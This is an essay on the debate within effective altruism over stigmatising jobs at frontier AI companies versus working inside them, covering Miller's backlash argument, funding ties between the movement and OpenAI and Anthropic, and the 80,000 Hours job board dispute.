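# Stigmatising work at frontier AI companies, or engaging them from inside, as ways to slow AI development

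## The two strategies and the ties between effective altruism and the AI companies

Some people who fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe work for the companies that build it, while others think that nobody should. The dispute is sharpest within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and many of whose members work on AI risk. One side wants people to refuse jobs at frontier AI companies, the handful of firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general models. It also wants the movement to treat such work as shameful, so that the companies lose recruits and standing and eventually slow down. The other side thinks that people who fear a catastrophe should take these jobs if they can use them to make a company's systems or conduct safer, because the people who decide how to build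 AI work there.

Most versions of either answer depend partly on what work she would do. Capabilities work is research, engineering or business work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring them sooner. Safety work aims to reduce the chance that those systems cause catastrophic harm. Some work is hard to classify. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It makes models easier to control, but it also arguably sped up the whole field by making them more useful. The example appears in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity within the movement. The charity thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up AI, including jobs in marketing and in raising money from investors.

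Moral stigmatisation means treating an activity, and the people who do it, as morally tainted, so that they lose status, friends, recruits and partners. It is harsher than criticism, which can leave a person's standing intact. Someone can tell a friend at OpenAI that the company released a model too early, and they can remain friends. Regulation binds a company regardless of what people think of its staff. A boycott withholds money or labour until the target meets a demand, whereas stigma has no obvious end date because nobody has the authority to call it off. Advocates of stigmatisation hope that shame will move engineers whom argument has not moved, which is also what worries its opponents.

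### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how firms, parties and states recover when their performance declines. Customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Exit works when managers feel the loss and can still fix the problem. It failed in the case Hirschman began from, the Nigerian railways, whose service stayed poor despite strong competition from lorries. Exit put no effective pressure on the railways because public funds cushioned them against the loss of customers, and it weakened voice because the shippers who would have complained loudest had already moved their goods to the road.

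Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes a member slow to leave and so gives voice time to work. Loyal members can still leave, and he thought voice needs that possibility, because managers listen harder to somebody who might resign.

Hirschman's framework gives reasons to doubt both strategies. If stigma keeps away only the most worried engineers, a company with many applicants may hardly notice, and it will have fewer people inside who object. An engineer who turns down a job offer is in an even weaker position than an employee who quits, because few managers will hear about the refusal. Inside engagement, which means taking or keeping a job at a frontier company in order to make its conduct or its systems safer, relies on voice, and Hirschman described how voice can fail. When an organisation produces a public evil, a member who leaves still has to live with the harm,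 so a dissenter can always find a reason to stay another year. His example was the American officials who opposed the war in Vietnam but kept their posts, and whose colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them. The resignations and open letters at AI companies in 2026 tested both mechanisms.

### How money and people passed between the movement and the companies

Potential campaigners against work at frontier AI companies have been funders, colleagues, housemates and spouses of the people they would condemn, whereas campaigners against tobacco or coal mostly came from outside those industries.

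In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research group. According to *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, with the money playing a minor part. Holden Karnofsky, the grantmaker's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy argued that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was making the argument for inside engagement as a funder instead of an employee. Open Philanthropy also disclosed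 that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017) objected to the grant at once, arguing in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that what OpenAI got from it was an endorsement, since the two organisations were validating each other. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, the movement vouched for the company rather than stigmatising it. It remains unclear what the board seat achieved. In an EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant recalled that Karnofsky encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to establish what any director's presence changed. The participant also rejected the idea that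 OpenAI owed its existence to the grant. The grant now looks small beside Open Philanthropy's support for the AI safety field, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts at more than $580 million.

Karnofsky's time on the board ended in 2021. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* reports that seven people, including both Amodeis, founded Anthropic that year after disagreeing with OpenAI's executives over how to build AI and leaving the company. Much of Anthropic's early money came from people in or near the movement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led a $124 million round that valued Anthropic at $623 million. The size of his stake is not public, but Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) quotes him as saying that several later rounds have diluted it. Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early. The largest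 early investment, $500 million, came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then one of the movement's main donors and is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX's stake sold for $884 million in 2024 and that the money went towards repaying the exchange's customers.

Staff have also moved from effective altruism to the AI companies. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy late in 2025, after almost seven years, to help write the document that describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. He went despite granting that Anthropic may already employ too much of the safety community's talent. Nearly 30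 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The OpenAI Foundation has also hired from the movement, recruiting its head of AI for disease prevention and treatment from Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy took in November 2025.

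Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

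These are promises and paper values. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Within a week of the listing, the share price had fallen below the offering price and the company was worth a little over $1 trillion. The founders can also revoke their pledges, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. It is also too simple to say that the wealth belongs to "effective altruists". The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the label, although Dario Amodei has publicly signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, to donate at least 10% of his income.

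### Why condemnation is costly, and whom it could reach

Charities have begun to plan around this money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds malaria prevention and similar work, to $1 billion, explaining that it expected considerably more funding of this kind in future. So a member of the movement who cares about bed nets or farm animals, and has no view about AI, now has a reason to hope that Anthropic's share price holds up. A campaign to make the company disreputable would threaten that price, and with it the funding for causes that the campaigners' own allies support.

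It is harder to tell whether the money already buys silence. Holly Elmore, who directs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. But she is a disappointed applicant, and a grantmaker can have other reasons to turn down a protest group. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." An EA Forum commenter quoted by Transformer made the more modest prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". That would only require donors to prefer charities that share their outlook, and it seems likely to hold to some degree. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Some organisations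 have tried to protect themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while the research group Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.

Stigmatising work at Anthropic is also personally difficult, because it means telling former colleagues, and in some cases relatives, that they are doing something shameful. It would raise the question of why the effective altruism movement helped fund the company. Even so, unease has grown. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, May 2026) compared the mood around Anthropic with the mood in the months before FTX collapsed, when money and attention energised many people and abrahamrowe felt that the movement's norms were slipping. At that time, abrahamrowe had drafted a public warning, and regretted keeping quiet.

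The ties that make it hard for effective altruists to condemn the AI companies also give their condemnation more force than an outsider's, because disapproval hurts most when it comes from people whose respect one wants. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic's prospectus presents devotion to its mission as an advantage in attracting talented staff, and lists drift from that mission as a risk to the culture on which its success depends. If the most safety-minded people came to see the mission as a pretext, the company would lose something it counts as an advantage.

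Some of this reach is formal. Anthropic's founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Employees hold a special class of share that gives them votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The newsletter writer thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and these employees can together overrule the trust. The employees with the most say are therefore those who have pledged the most to charity, and they are more likely to listen to a movement built around giving than to most others.

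Just over 60 current and former Anthropic employees had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, according to a Financial Times count reported by Dagens PS, while the company has a staff of about 5,300. Even if sympathisers outnumber pledgers several times over, most of the workforce has no strong tie to the movement. Judging by the conference list, the ties look weaker still at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stigma that spread through EA would therefore most affect Anthropic, which many members regard as the most careful of the frontier companies, and would have little effect on the others unless it also spread among the wider public.

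### The range of positions

Few people hold either position in its pure form. On the strictest view, everyone at a frontier company does wrong, including safety researchers, because they lend the company their talent and reputation. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued for broad moral condemnation of the industry. A narrower view is that only leaders and capabilities staff, such as those who scale up the next model, should be stigmatised, and not alignment researchers, who try to make models do what people intend. People who hold this view need a workable way to distinguish alignment work from capabilities work, but reinforcement learning from human feedback is both.

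Others condemn the companies but not the people who work for them. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 EA Forum post, says Anthropic was meant to stay close to the state of the art without racing ahead. It contrasts that aim with a company that was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and was working on coding agents that could lead towards self-improving AI. A reader can accept this criticism without thinking less of an engineer who takes a job there.

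80,000 Hours judges each role separately. It advises against work whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, though it allows exceptions, and it tells readers to be willing to leave. It acknowledges that some people think accelerating work is never acceptable until somebody has a plan to make AI safe. Carlsmith also judges the job separately from the employer. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less confident than he would like. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because a particular person's work there could be good even if the company's overall effect were bad.

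Those who encourage joining go further. They argue that if one company is more responsible than its rivals, and must stay at the frontier to set standards and influence governments, then even ordinary engineering or sales work there might reduce risk. The whole argument depends on the company being more responsible, and an employee is badly placed to check that once her savings are in its stock.

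People at the far end of the debate want AI to arrive faster. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen likened slowing AI to killing, arguing that AI would save lives. He would have the engineer take the job because it speeds up AI development, and he morally condemns those who would hold her back.

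## The case for public condemnation

The fullest argument for stigmatising AI work began as Miller's May 2023 entry in an essay competition on the future of AI, held by Open Philanthropy, which had once funded OpenAI. One question was how likely it was that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a smart human can, by January 2043. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Miller answered that most forecasters expect AGI too early because they leave out public anger.

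### The forecast

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The date of AGI depends on how hard the technical problem is, and also on how much talent, money, hardware and other resources go into solving it.
2. Most forecasters concentrate on the technical problem and assume that the resources will keep growing.
3. AI will take people's jobs, produce new kinds of pornography and help criminals to kill. Within twenty years, harms like these will probably provoke a lasting backlash.
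4. The backlash could turn into moral stigma against AI research and the people who do it.
5. Strong stigma would cut the industry off from talent, funding and suppliers, and would lead governments to restrict it by law.
6. AI researchers are used to prestige, have little practice in doing without it and could earn good money elsewhere, so many would leave.
7. Informal stigma would also make formal bans enforceable, because ordinary people would help to police them.
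8. So AGI is less likely to arrive by 2043 than most forecasters think.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that stigma could cut off the money and talent that few people would dispute AGI needs. Miller imagined severe stigma, with parents disowning children who work on AI, spouses divorcing them and landlords refusing to rent to them. Researchers in fields such as behaviour genetics have put up with hostility for decades, and he thinks that those who remain are unusually stubborn and self-sufficient. AI researchers are not used to such hostility, and they could move to cybersecurity or computer games. But behaviour genetics still exists, and by Miller's own account the researchers who stayed in it despite the stigma are the hardest to shame.

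He expected investors to leave too. Many already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling, and funds that screen companies on ethical grounds could add AI to the list. He also thought the stigma would spread between companies. If the public came to loathe OpenAI or DeepMind, it would think worse of Microsoft and Google, and falling share prices might force them to sell or close the offending unit. Law firms, banks, cloud providers and even caterers might turn AI companies away for fear of being stigmatised themselves.

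Miller expects law to follow stigma, because legislators seldom restrict what the public does not already condemn. He doubts that a worldwide ban on AGI is possible without worldwide stigma, and he cites the bans on chemical weapons and human cloning as cases where revulsion came first. He argues that revulsion would also help to enforce a ban. A government cannot watch every programmer, but people who think AGI research is evil will watch their colleagues and neighbours and report them. Prosecutors might not need a new law, since they could stretch existing ones, such as those against reckless endangerment.

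It is less clear that this would happen in time. Miller expected job losses to provoke a backlash within five to twenty years. One reader of the essay feared that most people wouldn't see the threat to their jobs until shortly before AI took them, and that by then they would have lost the economic power that makes workers' anger matter. Sexual and violent uses of AI might cause outrage sooner. Even so, the forecast requires some years between the first widespread harms and AGI, and Miller mostly assumed that gap rather than arguing for it.

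### From forecast to recommendation

Miller wrote in the essay that he took no position on whether a backlash would be good or bad. A reader could therefore accept his whole argument and conclude that AI companies should spend more on public relations. His forecast supports public condemnation by effective altruists only if the benefits of slowing AGI outweigh the drawbacks, and if condemnation by a fairly small movement would make the backlash noticeably stronger or earlier without doing more harm than good.

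*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) asked the charity to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies. In a comment on the post, Miller, who had earlier only predicted a stigma against AI work, urged effective altruists to band together, call for an immediate pause in AGI development and stigmatise any work in the AI industry. Part of his argument was that a decade of trying to influence the companies from inside had failed and that regulation showed some promise but was probably too slow, which left stigma. Ruling out the alternatives does not show that stigma would work, since all three approaches might fail.

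His other reason was that the two strategies conflict. If the movement helps AI companies recruit, even for a few carefully chosen safety jobs, it gives them its moral approval and can't then convince anyone that work there is shameful. This is a better argument, because it gives someone who favours stigma a reason to oppose inside engagement even when a particular safety job does some good.

In another exchange that year, Miller conceded that stigma is "a powerful but blunt instrument" that divides people into bad actors and everyone else, which conflicts with the intellectual standards effective altruists try to keep. He still thought it necessary, and considered OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an easy target. Someone in the discussion warned that openly attacking Altman might lead the industry to cut ties with everybody who works on AI safety. This didn't much concern Miller, who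 thought that asking OpenAI to pause until it had solved its safety problems was about as promising as asking a giant meat company to slow chicken production until it found kinder methods.

By 2025 Miller wanted to denounce individuals by name or by occupation. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, had called for more courage in talking about the technical dangers. Miller replied that people also need the courage to call those who create the dangers evil. He meant the industry's leaders, investors, lobbyists, defenders on social media and workers, including safety staff, whose work he described as performative and as public relations for their employers. After they had gone through intense shame, ostracism and months of despair, he wanted the movement to offer them a chance to redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers,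 telling the public what they had seen and joining the campaign against superhuman AI.

It's hard to see who could guarantee whistleblowers redemption. Campaigners who had persuaded the public that AI researchers are evil could not easily persuade it to forgive one of them. People also have to work at a company before they can blow the whistle on it, and condemnation might deter those most likely to speak out from joining.

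Miller's main reason for condemning people as well as risks is that it makes the warnings more credible. A parent who believed that someone was endangering her children would denounce that person and rally others against him. If effective altruists say that the AI industry may kill everyone's children but stay friendly with its engineers, the public may conclude that they don't believe their own warning. This argument has some merit because people judge how serious a warning is partly by how the person giving it behaves.

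The same public would also have to agree that the engineers are doing something terrible. One commenter, whom Miller had partly persuaded, pointed out that social disapproval seems to deter people from eating meat in parts of India where most people are already vegetarian, but thought stigma becomes that extreme only after a majority shares the moral judgement behind it. If that is right, effective altruists who denounced AI engineers before then would mostly be risking their own reputation.

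### Whom to condemn

In September 2025 Miller made his case at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, whose roughly 1,200 registered attendees included many Trump administration staff. He published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*. He warned that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI vastly smarter than all humans together, could exterminate humanity, and that even if it did not, it would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He called for a global ban and a campaign to ostracise anyone who tries to build ASI. He said its developers should be treated as traitors to their species and their nation.

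Underneath the talk, he went further and said that campaigners must stigmatise anyone "associated with" building AGI or ASI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to that wording. He favours stigma, regulation and financial pressure against the people responsible for building such systems, and he accepts that some of it will hit the wrong people. But he argued that people who develop self-driving cars are also associated with AI, as are people who work full-time to stop it. He granted that the public will never know exactly who is causing what, and asked only that campaigners help it direct stigma more accurately.

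Miller told him this was very reasonable and largely agreed. He did not object to people building narrow AI for a single purpose (he advises a matchmaking company that uses it). He wished there were better words to distinguish them from those trying to build a superintelligence.

Their agreement didn't settle the hardest case, that of a safety researcher at Anthropic who neither builds self-driving cars nor works to stop the company. Miller thinks technical safety work is often little more than cover for the companies' efforts to make AI more powerful, so he would presumably condemn her. By Habryka's standard, whether to condemn her depends on whether her work makes her responsible for the next model, which outsiders usually can't tell. If stigma is as blunt as Miller said in 2024, campaigners may not be able to spare her even if they want to.

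Some people object to condemning individual employees because they think nobody should criticise another person's choice of career. Effective altruists are badly placed to make this objection, because 80,000 Hours exists to tell people that some careers do far more good than others. A job that can deserve praise for its effects on strangers can also deserve criticism for them. Miller answered the objection by arguing that the companies pay people hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year, and that this pay leads them to ignore their own doubts, which makes the wrongdoing individual as well as collective. Holly Elmore makes a similar claim, that working inside the companies corrupts people.

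One person who replied to Miller's 2025 comment proposed condemning the work and not the worker. On this view, it is fair to tell an engineer that her work is evil, but telling her that she is evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Another commenter pointed out that a mistaken accusation is hard to take back, because the accuser has already encouraged others to shun the person. Miller accepted that he was closing off communication, but said that a decade of respectful conversation had achieved nothing and that it was better to polarise people while campaigners still had some leverage.

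An alignment researcher at OpenAI who read the exchange doubted that the tactic would work. Some participants had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews in the Holocaust. The researcher, who had lost relatives in the Holocaust, did not want to deal with people who made such comparisons. This is one person's reaction, and someone who was starting to feel ashamed might say the same thing. But the researcher took the risks seriously, had ordered Soares's book in advance and said debate with critics was welcome. If condemnation puts off someone like that, it is hard to see which engineers shame alone would win over. It might still deter people who have not yet joined.

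Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor who had expected to like the conference talk, raised a different objection. He thought it sensible to appeal to conservatives' own values, but Miller had said that AI should not become a partisan issue and then described it as the project of liberal, secular globalists. Sotala suggested that liberals who heard this might decide to support AI. Miller had also listed "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among the people with a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence. Many of the people who have worked longest on AI risk belong to that community, so listeners might learn to distrust the experts who could help them.

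Miller replied that he was choosing arguments each audience cares about. With conservatives he talks about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and with liberals he would talk about inequality. That justifies his choice of topics, but not his telling a roomful of conservatives that the AI industry's lobbyists serve "our political enemies". Sotala proposed a less divisive alternative, which was to tell conservatives that chatbots had begun to intrude on intimate relationships so badly that even liberals were worried.

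### The dispute over OpenAI jobs

Raemon's request in July 2024 was much milder than anything Miller wanted. 80,000 Hours keeps a public list of vacancies at organisations where it thinks readers can do good. Raemon asked it to stop steering people towards OpenAI by removing the company from the list, and asked other groups in the movement to do the same, for instance at their conferences' careers fairs. Raemon would have removed Anthropic as well, but thought that case less clear. Raemon accepted that the charity could go on publishing articles about whether to work at an AI company.

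Several safety researchers had left OpenAI that spring, some of them saying openly that they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. It had also emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, by threatening to take away shares they had already earned, although it later seems to have released most of them from the promise. Raemon concluded that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt, and that the movement should not help it recruit until it showed that a well-meaning person could achieve something there.

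Raemon did not rule out that a few people might do good at OpenAI. They would need an unusual ability to keep their own judgement under social pressure and a definite plan for dealing with the company, and such people rarely find jobs through public listings. Raemon also wanted OpenAI to be able to regain acceptance, but only through steps that required a sacrifice, such as Altman actually leaving, and not through an apology or a newly named safety team.

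Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed with much of this. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise preventing catastrophe. But he did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer, since an organisation whose mission he disagrees with can still offer a good job. After the spring's news, the board had dropped most OpenAI jobs and kept only those in information security and direct safety work. He judged these largely by team. He was glad for people to join the teams working on alignment and preparing for catastrophic risks, but was more doubtful about a team whose safety work might blend into product development.

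Much of the argument was about whether to believe OpenAI's job descriptions. Barnes did not expect them to be outright lies. Raemon answered that they could still mislead, because the company might use "alignment" to mean making its current products behave, or might be deceiving itself about how useful the work was. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one advertised alignment job was really capabilities work. Barnes said he would change his mind if a team's published research did not match its description.

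Other commenters on *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* asked what a listing adds, since OpenAI is the most famous AI company in the world and anyone capable of useful safety research there already knows that it is hiring. One concluded that the listing could sway only people who were still hesitating, by associating the job with the charity's good reputation. A defender of the board replied that it endorses roles, not employers, and that a job qualifies if it might be among the best for the right person on some plausible view of the world. He was still not convinced that the OpenAI listings improved anybody's plans.

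A survey could settle whether readers take a listing as praise. One participant said he would change his view if fewer than 10% of readers saw the board as endorsing the organisations on it, but nobody in the discussion had such figures. Without them, the critics' account of how people read is more believable. The board's heading described its jobs as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, and few people who skim a list read the disclaimers.

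Several people defended the listings on grounds of replaceability, the claim that refusing a job changes little because someone else will do it. They argued that if effective altruists stay away, OpenAI will hire somebody who cares less about safety. Raemon thought that this made the harm of any one person's joining small but did not remove it, because OpenAI is good at picking able people and moving them into capabilities work. Being chosen therefore suggests that you would do slightly more of that work than the next candidate. Whether such small differences add up to anything depends on the labour market and could not be settled in this dispute.

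Critics also objected to how OpenAI treats its staff. On LessWrong, where *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* also appeared, one critic called it irresponsible to refer anyone to the company without a warning. Another commenter thought that no job board should list an employer that had threatened to withhold pay its staff had already earned. The reply was that a job at a badly run employer can still be important, just as an underpaid government job can. But a government job's low pay is stated in the advertisement, whereas OpenAI's staff learned of the threats only later.

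One commenter objected to the pressure itself and told critics to persuade the charity with arguments instead. A critic replied that people with a stake in the charity are entitled to simply tell it what they think and let it respond with reasons. That seems right, at least in this thread, since Barnes gave reasons and changed some of what he did.

About a month later he reported that the board had rewritten its notes on OpenAI jobs so that readers would be less likely to infer an endorsement, and he credited the discussion for the change. The board kept listing the safety and security jobs. Raemon welcomed the new notes, and both acknowledged that they still disagreed.

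Critics had been complaining for longer than that. One recalled in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* writing to the charity's staff in 2023 about OpenAI and Anthropic jobs that looked like lobbying or engineering support, and about the lack of any warning to applicants. In February 2024 a staff member still defended listing some non-safety jobs at the companies because they could be the best career step for certain readers. By July the board no longer listed such jobs at OpenAI. Barnes attributed the tightening to the news about the company, so OpenAI's own conduct seems to have prompted the change after a year of complaints had failed to. The same critic counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board.

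None of this tests Miller's theory that stigma can slow the industry. When someone asked how much leverage the movement had, Raemon conceded that it had practically none and that OpenAI would probably not care. Raemon wanted to keep the movement's own judgement clear, so that newcomers would not mistake a dangerous employer for a worthy one. Others in the thread made similar proposals, such as a public commitment by student AI safety societies at leading universities, or an end to interviews with OpenAI staff on the charity's podcast. People could support all of these even if they thought stigma would never slow AI.

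### Whether enough stigma could form

One reader of Miller's essay thought the divorces and evictions he envisions were extremely unlikely, even if effective altruists put all their resources into bringing them about. The reader argued that people would blame a repellent sexual chatbot or a killer drone on its maker, not on AI as a whole. Plenty of other AI companies would look reasonable by comparison and join in the condemnation. The reader also thought behaviour genetics was a poor precedent. It is a small field with little funding, and even there the stigma has been far milder than what Miller describes.

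Miller answered a comparison with pornography, which has survived a great deal of stigma, by arguing that AI is more vulnerable to it. A pornographer can start with tens of thousands of dollars, whereas an AI company needs millions, a skilled staff, cloud computing and long-term premises, and stigma could interfere with each of these. He may well be right that the same amount of stigma would damage AI more than pornography, but that is no reason to expect the public to stigmatise AI that much. Less stigma could also be enough for his conclusion, which was only that a backlash will probably slow AGI. Mild stigma might slow it a little, provided that the companies could not easily replace the people they lost.

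AI may also be too broad a category to stigmatise. A commenter on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* thought the only close precedent was human cloning, a specialised technique that has uncertain benefits and is hard for a laboratory to hide. AI, the commenter argued, runs on computers that the whole economy uses, and "doing AI" is a much vaguer activity than working with human stem cells. Miller replied that the clear benefits come mostly from narrow AI, while those of AGI are "highly speculative". He added that other fields had also promised great benefits before stigma crushed them.

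Separating AGI from the rest of AI would answer the objection if the public could see the difference. But frontier companies sell general models that people already use for homework and programming, and the next version of the same product is the step towards AGI that Miller wants people to find evil. Customers who like the current version would have to be persuaded that the improved one is evil. That may be possible, but Miller's comparison with chemical weapons is little help, because the public never had a use for mustard gas.

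### The lives that faster AI might save

Some opponents of shaming reject the premise that slower AI development is better. One commenter on the EA Forum, who admitted the view was unusual within the movement, argued that the duty to make AI safe must be balanced against a duty to develop it soon, because it could speed up medical research and save people who will otherwise die waiting. The commenter was thinking of relatives, and pointed out that almost everyone has relatives in that position. On this view, a company such as Anthropic, which pursues both aims, deserves approval, and shaming its staff makes little sense.

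The standard reply in effective altruism is to multiply a small change in risk by the length of a very long future. Suppose AI would bring a million good years if it goes well, and a two-year delay makes that outcome one percentage point more likely. The delay loses two good years and gains an expected 10,000. It would be worth accepting if it improved the odds by more than 0.0002 percentage points, or two in a million.

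Someone objected that an early start could matter more than this allows. If the value of the world doubled every year, reaching 2^*t* after *t* years, starting a year sooner would double its value at every later date and so double the total. But the doubling would have to continue for as long as the future lasted. After 300 doublings, the value would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth must stop at some point, and after that a year's head start is worth about one year.

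The first commenter had a better defence, which was to give substantial weight to people alive now, who gain nothing from a million-year future unless they live to see it. But even if we count only them, the calculation does not clearly favour speed. There are about 8 billion people, so a delay that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 80 million of them. The delay would do more harm than good only if faster AI would have saved more than 80 million lives in the time lost. That could happen if the delay were long and the medical progress spectacular, but it is far less likely for a delay of a year or two.

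Another participant asked who had given the companies the right to gamble with everyone's life, whatever the odds. This objection is close to the centre of the moral case for condemnation, because people commonly blame those who endanger others without their consent, even when it turns out well. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that only consequences matter and that letting people die of disease is no better than putting them at risk.

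Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether delay would make AI safer, which the commenter doubted. By itself, stigma can at most delay AI development, and in his essay Miller hoped that researchers would use the time to find out whether anyone can make AI reliably follow human intentions, and how. He has since asked the movement to denounce the safety researchers working on that problem at the companies. If those researchers resigned, the delay would be wasted unless they continued the work elsewhere, without access to the newest models.

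## The case for working inside

Most arguments for taking a job at a frontier AI company begin with the access it gives. Safety researchers there can study stronger models than outsiders can, with more computing power and better experimental tools. 80,000 Hours adds that they will have stronger collaborators, and that people who write a company's safety rules do it better when they can talk to those who have to follow them. The charity thinks some of these jobs are probably among the most useful anywhere, and that they can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

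### The routes open to an insider

This access has produced some research. Even *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises all such engineers against joining, credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety papers and much of the world's work on interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a neural network. But it argues that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change that in time. It adds that if she does discover something important, her contract may forbid her to take it elsewhere.

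A few people who write a good safety policy can affect several companies at once. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents over the following year. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's policy appears to have influenced them. But if one company weakens its policy, rivals can copy that too. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told the podcast host Shapira that Evan Hubinger, who helped write Anthropic's first policy, had once argued to her that conditional commitments were the way to make AI safe. By her count, the company has since dropped its commitments twice, and Hubinger still works there. People who write such a policy rely on the company to keep it once doing so becomes expensive, or on a government to make it law before then.

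The case for security work depends less on how responsible the company is. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. 80,000 Hours therefore guesses that protecting powerful systems is useful however irresponsible their owner is, but says this is very much not true of communications jobs. Good security also protects a company's lead over its rivals, so someone who wants the company to fail might still object.

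An insider may also be among the first to see that a model is dangerous. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* accepts that somebody should be able to raise the alarm, but doubts that a new recruit would be. Companies are likely to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, some of whom already say in private that they would speak out. An employee can probably blow the whistle only once, because the company will then keep her away from sensitive research, and this tempts her to wait for better evidence until it is too late. The evidence that alarms her may also fail to alarm a politician. Whistleblowing is therefore a poor reason for a junior engineer to join, though it is a reason for worried senior staff to stay, because they have access to the sensitive information.

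The remaining argument is influence over colleagues, but 80,000 Hours gives it little weight. It calls such influence a possible bonus of a job worth doing for other reasons, and warns that someone who argues badly for caution can make the whole case for it look weak. It advises reformers to spend almost all their time doing their jobs well, since criticism counts for more from a high performer. This is sensible advice in any workplace, but an engineer on a capabilities team who follows it will earn her influence by helping to advance the capabilities that worry her.

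*Several promising software engineers have asked me* is blunter about the difficulty of steering a company from within. A reformer would have to reach a senior position in an organisation committed to speed without giving up her own views, push against the company's financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to have an effect. The author thinks safety-minded staff at OpenAI have already tried this and lost.

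These routes cover a minority of jobs. 80,000 Hours concedes that most of the others mainly speed up AI, and recommends avoiding those unless one has great trust in the company's leaders. It has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for work on catastrophic risk try out for other roles, so someone who chooses a job carefully may still end up in a different one.

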